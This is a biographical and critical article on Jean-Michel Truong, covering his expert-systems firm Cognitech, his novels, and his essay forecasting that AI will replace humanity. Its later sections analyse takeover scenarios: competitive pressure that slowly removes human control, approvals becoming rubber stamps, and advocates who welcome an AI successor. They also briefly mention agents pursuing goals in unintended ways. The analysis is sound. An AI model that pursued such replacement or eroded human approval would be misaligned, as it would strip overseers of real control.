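# Jean-Michel Truong: AI entrepreneur, China specialist and novelist

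## How did Jean-Michel Truong come to artificial intelligence, and what did his company make?

Jean-Michel Truong is a French novelist and essayist who worked in the artificial intelligence industry in the 1980s and later on China. Author notes credit him with founding Cognitech, a Paris company that made expert systems, which are programs that apply rules based on a human specialist's knowledge to reach a diagnosis or decision. Readers know him mostly for predicting that a non-human intelligence he calls the Successor will take humanity's place.

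Library catalogues, databases of fiction and the trade literature of the time support the following dates:

- 16 April 1950: birth in Wasselonne, a small town in Alsace.
- By 1986: Cognitech is in business in Paris.
- 1988: Prentice Hall publishes an English textbook on expert systems with Truong as one of three authors.
- 1989: his first novel appears. Presses Pocket follows with a paperback of Truong's *Reproduction interdite* (1990).
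- Late 1980s, probably: a competitor, Framentec, buys Cognitech.
- 1999: the publisher Denoël brings out Truong's *Le successeur de pierre* (1999), a novel of 542 pages.

Truong was a student sometime before 1986, but the exact dates are unclear. LibraryThing's *Jean-Michel Truong*, a page written by users of the book-cataloguing site, lists three institutions in Strasbourg: the Collège épiscopal Saint-Étienne (a Catholic school), the Université Louis Pasteur and the Université Marc Bloch. It gives no subjects, degrees or years. His subjects can't be inferred from the universities either, because Louis Pasteur taught psychology and economics as well as the sciences and medicine, while Marc Bloch taught the humanities. Marc Bloch only took that name in 1998, so either Truong studied there in his late forties or, more likely, whoever filled in the page used the new name for the older university.

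His teaching is even less certain. The same page lists "lecturer" among his occupations, which could mean a university post or could translate *conférencier*, someone who gives talks. So the most important step here, from Strasbourg to artificial intelligence, is missing. The firmest evidence of his technical career comes from the textbook.

That book is *Expert Systems: Principles and Practice* (1988), by Bonnet, Haton and Truong-Ngoc. Truong signed his technical work with the longer surname. The library catalogue of Texas A&M University lists Alain Bonnet as main author, along with Jean-Paul Haton and "Truong-Ngoc, J.-M. (Jean-Michel)". It gives birth years for Bonnet (1945) and Haton (1943) but not for Truong-Ngoc, so the catalogue alone can't prove that the engineer and the novelist are the same man. Author Wars' *Jean-Michel Truong*, an entry in a database of fiction, gives the novelist's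 legal name as "Xuân Truong Ngoc, Jean-Michel Charles" and his birthplace as Wasselonne. The two are very probably the same man, since they share a first name and a rare double surname, and author notes say the novelist worked in the engineer's field.

The textbook seems to be a translation. InterEditions in Paris had published Bonnet's *Systèmes-experts* (1986), with a subtitle that means "towards technical mastery", and the Texas catalogue lists both English and French as languages of the 1988 book. One library record of the French volume names only Bonnet, which might mean that the other two joined for the English edition, but catalogue entries often list only the first author. The book by Bonnet and colleagues is 228 pages long, short for a textbook billed as covering both theory and application. A notice in the journal *Robotica*, *Expert Systems by A. Bonnet, J.P. Haton, J.M. Truong-Ngoc*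 (1988), gave its price as £11.95. Even without the publisher's blurb, these records show that Truong was explaining expert systems to other engineers in print by 1988 at the latest.

### How an expert system reaches a diagnosis

*Animer une base de connaissance* (2025), a French paper on representing knowledge, describes the two parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds rules and facts about a narrow field, and the inference engine applies those rules to the case at hand.

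Here is an invented example. Suppose a railway wants help with doors that report faults, and an experienced fitter has dictated four rules:

1. If the driver's panel shows "door open" and the door is visibly shut, then the warning is false.
2. If the warning is false and the wiring to the door sensor is intact, then the sensor is faulty.
3. If the sensor is faulty, then replace the sensor.
4. If the panel shows "door open" and the door has stopped halfway, then clear the door track.

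A technician types in that the panel shows "door open" and that the door is visibly shut. The engine compares these facts with the "if" part of every rule. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the engine adds "the warning is false" to the facts of the case. Rule 4 doesn't apply because the door hasn't stopped halfway.

The engine then goes through the rules again with three facts instead of two. Rule 2 is now half satisfied because the warning is false. Nobody has entered anything about the wiring, so the program displays the question "Is the wiring to the sensor intact?" The technician tests the circuit with a meter and answers yes. Rule 2 now applies and adds the fact that the sensor is faulty. On the next pass, that fact satisfies rule 3, and the program prints advice to replace the sensor.

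Engineers call this reasoning from facts to conclusions forward chaining. An engine can also run the same four rules backwards. It starts from a possible conclusion ("replace the sensor"), finds the rule that would yield it, and checks that rule's conditions, so the technician supplies only the facts needed. This backward chaining suits diagnosis well when there are few possible causes and each test takes time.

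The engine contains no knowledge of doors, so the same engine can diagnose brakes if someone replaces the four rules with two hundred about brakes. Separating the engine from the rules made a software market possible. A company could sell an engine with an empty knowledge base (a "shell") for customers to fill, or fill it itself and sell the finished system.

It also made the reasoning easy to check. If the technician doubts the advice, the program can list rules 1, 2 and 3 and the facts that triggered them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts this among the great strengths of expert systems, which dominated the field in the 1980s. It adds that they did not hallucinate as long as the facts and rules were correct and the engine was sound.

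That condition is hard to meet. A loose connector, for example, may pass the meter test while the train stands still and fail once the train moves. Rule 2 is then wrong, but the program will still reason correctly from it and order a new sensor. Fixing this takes another rule, which somebody has to get from the fitter, who may recognise a loose connector by feel and never have put that knowledge into words. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck: interviewing specialists and turning what they knew into formal rules was slow and expensive, and often they couldn't say what they knew. This kept companies from building and maintaining systems with broad enough coverage. For a small firm that lived on such projects, it added to the cost of every contract.

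### Who founded Cognitech?

Cognitech existed by 1986, when Dubois (1986), in *Special report—artificial intelligence in France*, named it as one of the smaller private companies doing research in the field, alongside ITMI in Meylan, near Grenoble, and Framentec, then in Monaco. Jean-Claude Rault, describing the industry at the end of 1987 in *A survey of French developments in knowledge based systems*, wrote that most of the small French firms selling knowledge-based systems had started within the past five years. If Cognitech was typical, it began between about 1983 and 1986, but it could be somewhat older.

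The trade literature doesn't help identify Cognitech's founder. Rault lists the company and its products but doesn't name anyone who ran it. The only people he connects with its software are T. Andro and M. de Beaumont, who published a two-page article about the Cognitif tool in a French technical magazine in 1987. He doesn't say whether they worked for the company. The abstract of Dubois's report mentions Cognitech but no individuals, and Tech Monitor, a technology news site, covered the company's sale without mentioning Truong.

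Surveys of products seldom name founders, so Truong's absence from them isn't evidence that he didn't found Cognitech. But the claim that he did rests on author notes, which generally come from an author or a publisher. It's plausible, since he co-wrote a textbook on expert systems in these years. He might also have been one of several founders, or have joined the company early and led it. The company's original registration papers would be the place to look for the founding date and the first directors.

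### What Cognitech sold

The company sold tools for building expert systems and also built systems for particular customers. Combining Rault's survey with two Tech Monitor reports gives this catalogue:

| Product | Purpose | Partner or customer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argone | Tool for building expert systems | None named | Rault |
| Cognitif | Tool for building expert systems | None named | Rault |
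| SAOR | Processing administrative documents | IGIRS | Rault |
| SYMA | Settling pensions | Ministry of Defence | Rault |
| RUFUS | Diagnosing faults in motors, doors and brakes on the RER, the Paris regional express railway | RATP, the Paris transport authority | Tech Monitor (Rault names RATP alone) |
| Name not given | Identifying ovarian and other cancers | None named | Tech Monitor |

Rault describes SYMA in English as "pension liquidation", which in French administrative language means working out what a retiring person is owed and starting the payments. The task suits an expert system well because the rules already exist as regulations and don't have to be obtained from a specialist. The same may be true of SAOR, depending on the documents involved.

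RUFUS is the product closest to the invented door example, but Cognitech's part in it is uncertain. Rault credits the system to RATP, while Tech Monitor, reporting on the yearly expert-systems conference in Avignon, wrote that RATP had developed it "in conjunction with Cognitech". Rault lists SAOR under both Cognitech and IGIRS, so his format alone doesn't explain why he left Cognitech out here. Perhaps RATP's engineers wrote the rules using a Cognitech tool, and Rault credited the owner of the finished system. That would fit both accounts, but it's a guess.

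The Avignon report mentions the cancer product in only half a sentence, and it is unknown whether any hospital used it. According to Rault, many medical projects in France had produced prototypes for evaluation and a few had recently come onto the market, but it was too soon to judge their success.

### Was Cognitech a pioneer?

Descriptions of Cognitech as a pioneer should be weighed against the size of its field. Rault counted about 80 French companies offering tools for this kind of work by the end of 1987, including start-ups, large software houses and computer makers such as Bull. His count excludes foreign firms operating in France.

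Many companies were interested in expert systems, but most had not committed to building one. Of the 200 users who replied to a questionnaire sent to 1,000 companies in the last quarter of 1987, 30% had developed an expert system or were developing one, 20% were looking into it, and 25% were thinking about a prototype within six months. Uninterested companies probably didn't reply, so the true shares were lower. A separate survey of banks, traders and insurers found that only 7% had developed a system. Tech Monitor reported that the organisers of the Avignon conference put annual spending by large French companies and utilities at about $50 million, roughly 7% of the American figure. It also cited a survey in which 61% of potential users were still undecided about what expert systems could do for them.

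These sources had reasons to be optimistic about the market, so it was, if anything, smaller than they suggested. Rault worked at EC2, which sold the Avignon conference proceedings and published newsletters on the subject, and the other estimate came from the conference's organisers.

Work on expert systems in France began before Cognitech. The state computing agency ADI had included them in its work since 1980, and the Avignon workshops had met every year since 1981. French researchers had largely designed Prolog, one of the main programming languages for this kind of reasoning. According to Rault, most of the projects under way in 1987 grew out of earlier work that government agencies had usually funded. *Animer une base de connaissance* places the archaeological systems of Jean-Claude Gardin and his collaborators among the first in France, but the publications it cites for them date from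 1987 to 1990, so they can't show that Gardin came before Cognitech.

There is a better case for calling Cognitech an early private company. Dubois's abstract listed it in 1986 as one of three small firms. In Rault's sample of about twenty French tools for building expert systems, it is the only company with two entries of its own. It looks weaker in finished applications, where Rault lists it twice and Framentec six times. Without a founding date, nobody can say which of the three small firms came first, so the evidence supports little more than calling Cognitech one of the earlier small companies in the French market.

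### The sale

Like many small technology firms in France, Cognitech depended partly on public help. When Rault was writing, ANVAR, a state agency that supported the commercial use of research, had recently helped it raise capital. Its private backers included the Banque Nationale de Paris. But Rault noted that government funding for research and development had declined over the previous two years, and he suspected that France had more products than its market could support. Several mergers had already taken place, and the industry expected more.

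After a year of poor results, Cognitech's investors decided on a radical restructuring, and Framentec bought the company, Tech Monitor reported. Framentec belonged to Framatome, the French builder of nuclear reactors, and had a fault-finding system called Maintex at about 25 industrial sites. Framentec and Cognitech were selling similar products to the same customers, so Tech Monitor wrote that Cognitech was unlikely to survive as a separate business.

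The company, which had government customers, two tools of its own and backing from a bank, sold for around eight million francs, then about $1.3 million. That was about a third more than the national artificial intelligence research programme's grants for 1985, which Dubois puts at six million francs shared among 17 teams, excluding salaries.

The sale probably took place in 1988 or soon after. Rault still listed Cognitech and Framentec as separate firms at the end of 1987, and the exchange rate in Tech Monitor's report, a little over six francs to the dollar, fits the late 1980s.

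Some employees resigned in protest because they believed Framentec would strip out the research into medical and other diagnostic systems for short-term gain. It is not known whether Truong resigned with them, had left earlier, or stayed on for a time under the new owner, or why he left. His first novel came out in 1989, a year after the textbook, so he was probably already writing fiction while the company was in trouble or changing hands.

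## What did he do in China, and what are his novels about?

Truong's work on China is the least documented part of his career. According to author notes, it came after his years in artificial intelligence, but the catalogues and databases of his books give no employer, job title or dates for it. They also list no non-fiction by him about China.

"China specialist" is a safer description of Truong than "sinologist", though even that depends on the author notes. Strictly, a sinologist is a scholar who reads Chinese and studies China's language, history or literature, but people also use the word loosely for a consultant or engineer who has done business there for years. A thesis, a translation or an article in a journal of Chinese studies would support the strict sense, but the same records list none by him.

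China appears in his fiction as the destination of the train in his third novel. This isn't evidence of what he did there, because novelists often write about places where they have never worked.

### *Reproduction interdite*: human cloning

Truong's first novel, from 1989, is about human cloning. To clone an animal, a biologist takes the nucleus of one of its cells, which holds nearly all its genes, and puts it into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. If the egg develops, the newborn is in effect a much younger twin of the original animal. By 1989 biologists had cloned sheep this way from embryo cells, but nobody had yet cloned a mammal from an adult, which copying a known person would require.

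The title means "reproduction prohibited", the notice French publishers print in books to warn off copiers. Applying it to people is a joke, but it raises a serious question. A copyright notice protects somebody's property, so would a human clone belong to the person who supplied the genes, to whoever paid for the procedure, or to nobody? Biology supports the last answer, since a clone has its own body and life, as a twin does. But a society that made clones for a purpose would have a strong motive to decide that they belonged to somebody.

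After the book came out, Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell in 1996, and France made cloning a person a crime "against the human species" in 2004. By the time Gallimard printed Truong's revised edition in April 2015, the book's title also described French law.

How much he revised is unclear. The 2015 edition has 562 pages and Truong's 1990 paperback has 428, but page counts are a poor guide to the length of a text. His second novel, for example, grew by almost a hundred pages between its first edition and a later paperback, though the paperback's catalogue entry doesn't mention any revision.

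### *Le successeur de pierre*: life in sealed units

The second novel, which Denoël published in April 1999, is about people who live in sealed units and communicate through a network. E. M. Forster used a similar idea in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in underground cells, talk through screens and depend on a machine for everything they need. When the machine breaks down, they die. Truong's title suggests a different ending, in which something replaces humanity.

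The network that holds such a society together is also its weak point. People who never leave their units can't check what they see on a screen against the world outside. A friend at the other end might be one person, a committee or a program, and the messages could look the same. The residents might not notice if the network stopped serving them or could run without them.

The title is a pun that works only in French, where *Pierre* is the name Peter and *pierre* means stone. *Le successeur de Pierre*, with a capital P, is the pope, whom Catholics regard as the successor of Saint Peter, while *le successeur de pierre* is a successor made of stone. The two phrases sound the same, and they look the same on a cover set in capitals.

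The pun goes back to the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus tells Peter that he is the rock on which the church will stand. The wordplay works better in French than in English. Truong turns a phrase about continuity into one about replacement. Each pope succeeds another human being and keeps the same institution going, but a successor of stone would not be human. Stone is also a fair description of a computer, since its chips are made of silicon, which comes from quartz.

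Of Truong's novels, this one has the best evidence of recognition. It won the Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French prize for science fiction and fantasy, in 2000. Author Wars lists the category as French-language novel but gives no year. BDFI, a French-language database of the same genres, lists the prize beside two other awards from 2000, Vernor Vinge's John W. Campbell Memorial Award for *A Deepness in the Sky* and Bruce Sterling's Arthur C. Clarke Award for *Distraction*.

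The prize shows that specialists in the genre rated the book highly against other French novels of its year, but not that they believed its prediction. The novel also lasted commercially. Gallimard published it in the Folio science-fiction series in 2012, thirteen years after the first edition.

### What an academic critic made of it

Scholars wrote about his work later, and they were more interested in the human body than in computers. *Faire corps* (2017), issue 38 of the Grenoble journal *Iris*, has a group of articles on how people imagine the contemporary body and how that affects identity. One of them, by Tony Thorström of Uppsala University, has a title that translates as "Towards an ontology of emergence: processes of materialisation and redistribution of agency in *Le Successeur de pierre* by Jean-Michel Truong".

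Thorström argues that the novel leads readers to an ontology, or account of what exists, in which human identity is "emergent", meaning that it arises from the interaction of parts, none of which has it alone. He contrasts this with two more familiar views: anthropocentrism, which makes the human being the centre and measure of everything, and dualism, which treats mind and body as separate things, so that the body is only where the mind lives.

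The French abstract almost certainly contains a slip. It describes Truong as "substituant un point de vue anthropocentrique et dualiste à une ontologie de l'émergence". In French, *substituer A à B* means to put A in the place of B, so in this sentence Truong replaces emergence with anthropocentrism and dualism. The English abstract describes him as "substituting" the old view "with" an ontology of emergence, which in current usage means the reverse. The word "towards" in the article's title fits the English version.

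Thorström's earlier work also makes it unlikely that he meant Truong restores the human-centred view. Avhandlingar.se's *Sökning*, a search page for Swedish dissertations, lists his 2015 thesis on animals in Michel Houellebecq's novels, whose title begins "At the borders of anthropocentrism".

Thorström draws on three thinkers, and each of them makes the sealed units look different.

- Félix Guattari, a French psychoanalyst and philosopher, held that a self is the joint product of many things, including family, language, institutions and machines. On this view the unit and the network are part of what makes the resident who he or she is.
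- Mark B. N. Hansen, an American media theorist, argues that digital information has no meaningful form until a living body perceives it. The body in the unit would then be doing essential work, even if its owner thinks of life as something that happens online.
- Brian Rotman, a mathematician who turned to cultural theory, argues that alphabetic writing separated words from the speaker's body and so encouraged belief in bodiless beings, such as God and the soul. He thinks digital networks are now producing a self that is plural and spread out.

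Rotman suits this novel particularly well, because its title joins the head of a church to a thing of stone.

But the premise also fits a dualist reading. Shutting people away and connecting them by network makes most sense to a society that already thinks the mind is what matters and the body can be stored. Whether the book supports Thorström depends on how it treats that belief. The novel is an argument against dualism if the residents turn out to be wrong about themselves, but it comes closer to an argument for dualism if the network can carry everything important about a person.

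Hansen's theory is also hard to reconcile with the title. If information needs a living body before it means anything, then a successor made of stone could inherit all of humanity's data without understanding any of it. Someone who expects such a successor to think has to reject that part of his theory or explain what would serve the body's function in a machine.

In his abstract, Thorström links the novel to information and communication technologies, which he sees as closely connected to how posthuman beings take material form and act. He doesn't mention Cognitech there, so the abstract can't support the common assumption that Truong was turning his own engineering experience into fiction.

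### *Eternity Express*: pensioners on a train to China

In the third novel, *Eternity express*, Western pensioners are on a train to China. Albin Michel published it in 2003. According to Author Wars, it is 300 pages long, which makes it by far the shortest of the three, and a Presses Pocket paperback followed in November 2004.

In France, the contributions of today's workers pay today's pensions. When the number of pensioners rises faster than the number of workers, the state has to raise contributions, cut pensions or make people retire later, all of which are unpopular with voters. Moving pensioners abroad seems to avoid these choices, because if nurses and housing cost a fifth as much there, the same pension buys about five times as much care. Companies had already moved factories to China to cut costs, and Truong applies the same reasoning to pensioners in the novel.

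The problem was close in 2003, because French people could then retire at 60 and the first post-war baby boomers would reach that age in 2006. Truong, born in 1950, belonged to the generation he put on the train in the novel.

The moral question depends on what "sent" means. A pensioner who chooses a cheaper country and can come home again has made a bargain, possibly a good one. That is very different from leaving because life at home has become unbearable, or leaving without a return ticket, even if the brochure is the same. For European readers, a train that carries away people whom a society no longer wants to support will also recall the deportations of the Second World War.

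### A later title, and the size of his readership

LibraryThing lists one further title, *Reprendre – Ni sang ni dette*. *Reprendre* can mean "to take back" or "to resume", and the rest means "neither blood nor debt". The entry has no date, publisher or genre, so it is unclear whether this is a fourth novel, an essay or something else. The site's users have catalogued only one copy.

His other books have more readers there, but only 121 members own anything by him, and the average rating is 3.7 out of 5. One of the two reviews calls the book a pity "because it has potential", though its writer wonders about being too hard to please. The site's users are a small, self-selected group, and a French author's readers may well list their books elsewhere. The prize and the reissues are better evidence that his novels found an audience in France.

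## Why does he expect artificial intelligence to replace humanity?

Truong made his case for the Successor in a nonfiction essay, *Totalement inhumaine*, probably published in 2001. He expects humanity's tools to overtake it, partly because he thinks software can evolve much as living things do.

He explained the evolutionary part in an interview with *Epok*, the magazine of the French book and electronics chain Fnac. lepoulpe (2001) summarised the interview in *Une vision génétique de l'open source*, posted on 10 December 2001 on LinuxFr, a French site for free software users. According to this summary, Truong expected technology to overtake humanity soon, in particular because programs would exchange "genetic" material. The post doesn't name the essay, though the date and subject fit. The only passage it quotes is about Microsoft and Linux, which mattered to the site's readers, so the summary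 may give open source more weight than Truong did.

### The argument in steps

Steps 3 and 6 below are based on the interview. The others are a reconstruction using the simplest claims that would connect those two, and Truong may have put them differently.

1. Intelligence is something a system does with information, such as solving problems or making plans.
2. Other materials could do what a brain does with information, so intelligence needn't stay in human bodies.
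3. Programs exchange parts, as sexual reproduction mixes genes, and improve faster as a result.
4. Computer networks let people copy the programs that work best and drop the rest, so each generation starts from better material. The Successor consists of this growing stock of software and the machines that run it.
5. The people doing the copying want ordinary things, such as lower costs or a printer that works. None of them has to want a Successor.
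6. The tools overtake humanity, and something non-human takes its place.

It is unclear which critics responded to Truong by name, or how he replied. The objections below apply generally to arguments like his.

### Can intelligence leave the human body?

The first two steps rely on an old idea in the philosophy of mind, that something is a thought because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Just as a clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal, a mind might run on nerve cells or on chips. The "stone" in the title of Truong's 1999 novel could then support a mind as well as flesh does.

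Expert systems, which his old industry built, partly support this. If the fitter in the door example retired, the four rules would still find faulty sensors, but they would lack the fitter's feel for a loose connector. Perhaps much of human intelligence is like that feel, and only a body with enough hands-on experience can have it.

Yann LeCun, who used to head AI research at Meta, makes a modern version of this objection. According to the French podcast episode *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* (2026), he stresses that current systems fail at some physical and practical tasks that children learn naturally, and he thinks large language models won't be enough to reach general intelligence. But his remedy is more software, in the form of "world models" that would learn how their surroundings behave, predict the effects of their own actions and plan accordingly. His objection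 therefore concerns how and when general intelligence will be reached, and does not refute Truong's second step.

The philosopher John Searle argued that there is no reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything, just as nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a rainstorm. If Searle is right, the Successor might have no inner life, but it could still do the work, which is all Truong's prediction requires. The objection matters more to whether replacement would be a loss.

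### Is evolution a metaphor here or a mechanism?

Truong's answer about Microsoft is the only reasoning that lepoulpe quotes directly. He said that a dominant program limits the evolution of the others, but that the free-software movement would break that dominance. Linux, a free operating system, could exchange its "mutations" with other programs, and he said genetics had shown that sexual reproduction was superior to asexual reproduction.

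Some arithmetic shows why exchange might matter so much. Suppose ten teams start with the same program and each finds one useful improvement a year, always a different one. After five years, each version has five improvements if the teams keep their code to themselves, but can have fifty if they share everything. In general, sharing can multiply the improvements in each version by the number of teams. Geneticists make a similar argument for the benefits of sexual reproduction. It can combine helpful mutations from two animals in one descendant, whereas in an asexual species both mutations have to arise in the same line.

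However, the parts of a piece of software have to work together. Fifty improvements make 1,225 pairs, any of which might conflict, and somebody has to find out which ones do. In Linux, maintainers do most of this work when they review proposed changes and accept or reject them.

The biology is also less one-sided than Truong suggested. In most sexual species males don't bear young, so an asexual female who produces only daughters can multiply up to twice as fast. Bacteria reproduce by dividing and have done very well. They also pick up useful genes from one another, sometimes across species, which resembles a programmer copying code from an unrelated project more closely than sex does. Truong could have made the same argument with that comparison.

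A harder problem is that he may have mistaken a comparison with evolution for a cause of humanity's replacement. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and some variants leaving more copies than others. Software meets these conditions, so it can fairly be said to evolve. But people do most of the copying, and they keep what is useful to them. Farmers have selected wheat this way for about ten thousand years, and it now covers a large part of the earth's farmland without having replaced them. For programs to become a Successor rather than better tools, they would have to start spreading for reasons other than their usefulness to people.

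Some programs were already doing so in 2001, the year of the interview. That July, a worm called Code Red copied itself onto roughly 360,000 computers in less than a day without their owners' consent. But a person had written Code Red, and it didn't improve as it spread. Truong's argument requires software that does both without help.

A takeover may also seem to require goals, which networks lack. This objection doesn't affect the middle of the argument, because evolution doesn't require goals. The influenza virus spreads without any. The objection has more force against the last step, because taking humanity's place sounds like running things, which involves aims. People now supply those aims by giving goals to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and the agents sometimes pursue them in ways nobody intended. This is still a long way from a network with a purpose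 of its own.

### Could people refuse to hand over control?

The fifth step, that ordinary interests drive the replacement, is probably the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on genetics. Suppose two freight companies employ dispatchers to decide which lorry goes where. Each charges €100 for a delivery that costs €96, and keeps €4. Then one of them replaces its dispatchers with a program, which cuts the cost to €93. It lowers its price to €98, takes customers from its rival and earns €5 a delivery. The rival can match the price and keep €2, or buy the same program. Once both have it, competition might push the price down to €97, so that each company earns €4 again, but without dispatchers. Neither company set out to remove people from the decision, but one that rehired its dispatchers would lose three quarters of its profit.

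A law could require both companies to keep human dispatchers, and neither would then lose by doing so, as long as the law covered every competitor and the dispatchers really made the decisions. But a dispatcher who has to approve 600 of the program's choices in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and will soon be approving nearly all of them.

Refusal became a public issue in November 2026, when Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, opposed any "handover" of society to AI. Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (2026) reported that Wang saw a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence was arriving and thought the next year would be decisive. Euronews put his warning in the headline of *Le patron de l’IA de Meta alerte contre une société livrée aux machines* (2026). Others want the opposite. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised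 an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

People can most easily refuse to hand over control when somebody openly proposes it, but a supporter of Truong could reply that nobody needs to. The freight companies handed over only tasks, and if hospitals, banks and ministries do the same, each for good reasons, people could lose control of the whole. But a government that lets software sort its post still governs, and some tasks are much easier to take back than others.

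Wang's position shows how hard it is to hand over tasks without handing over control. *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* reports that he expects AI to automate much of scientific research soon, including research on AI itself. He treats safety and governance as priorities, and he could want automated laboratories and still want people to run society. But once programs design their successors, the people in charge may have to approve work they can't check.

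Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and essayist, accepts more of the case for machines. In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* (2026), he said that AI might, rationally speaking, govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He calls it an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity, which is close to Truong's language. He suggests that AI shouldn't improve itself without control or make decisions without human authorisation. Both limits assume that people can refuse, and the second has the dispatcher's problem.

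The dispute is evidence against the idea that nobody will notice a handover until it is over. It is weaker evidence on whether noticing is enough to stop one, since Meta, where Wang runs AI, is competing to build the systems.

### Does he think replacement would be a loss?

In lepoulpe's summary of the interview, Truong predicts that artificial intelligence will overtake humanity but passes no judgement on this. The summary uses the French word *dépassée*, meaning "overtaken" or "outstripped", which is milder than "replaced". Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s, and people still play chess. Working horses fared worse when engines overtook them, because their owners had kept them for their labour and began to breed fewer. Which outcome humans face depends on who decides what they are for.

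The word *inhumaine* in the essay's title can mean "not human", which would describe the Successor, or "cruel", which would be a criticism of it. The adjective is feminine, so it could describe *intelligence* or *vie* (life), among many other nouns. Truong had already based one title on a pun, so he may well have wanted both meanings.

The foreword to a text on posthumanism by the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) lists several forms that a species after ours might take: cyborgs full of electronics, beings with altered genomes, or software, if people get rid of their bodies. The Successor is closest to the software, but Truong expects it to grow out of people's tools, whereas in the foreword people themselves turn into the new species. Someone who hopes to live on as a program could welcome the foreword's version and dread Truong's. In a third possibility, between these two, people and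 machines come to depend on each other so closely that they evolve together, as cells did with the bacteria that became their source of energy. Anyone who argues from evolution that machines will replace people has to explain why this wouldn't happen instead.

It isn't clear what Truong thinks people should do. In his answer about Microsoft, he makes a forecast and gives no advice. But if exchange between programs brings the Successor closer and a dominant program holds back the others, anyone who wants to delay the Successor has a reason to prefer monopolies and closed code. Supporters of free software, who had reason to like the interview, would not welcome that conclusion. The conclusion may also be wrong, since a monopoly with enough money could improve its own software very quickly.

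### How the prediction stands in late 2026

The forecast about Linux came partly true. Linux is at the core of Android phones, runs many of the internet's servers and, since 2017, has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Windows still runs most desktop computers, though Microsoft now supplies a version of Linux with it. Exchange between programmers surely helped, but Linux was also free of charge, so its success doesn't clearly support the genetic theory. AI fits the theory less well. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, whose inner workings outsiders can't copy or recombine. On Truong's reasoning, software that anyone can copy and recombine should have had the advantage. He could answer that the exchange took place earlier, in published research and in the human writing that companies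 use to train such models.

*La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* suggests judging AI by its performance, range of skills and autonomy. On performance, the proof is about as strong as evidence gets, because mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for more than 160 years. On range, Imperatrice quotes LeCun as objecting that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several American cities, but they run on specialised systems, so his objection to general ones still has some force. As for autonomy, Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, and people still build the data centres and decide what to train. Truong was therefore right that software would come to outperform people at some of their hardest intellectual work, but it hasn't replaced them.

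No present evidence can show whether AI will replace humanity. Truong said it would happen "before long" without giving a year, so his prediction is hard to disprove. Benchmarks also couldn't settle whether a Successor would be conscious or whether its arrival would be a loss. Faggella's guests and their critics could disagree about the loss even if they agreed on every test result.

### Has he changed his mind?

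Truong gave the *Epok* interview 25 years ago, long before the language models of the 2020s. It's unclear what he thinks of them, or whether he still expects a Successor. Gallimard reissued his novel about one in 2012, but that doesn't show he still believed the forecast.
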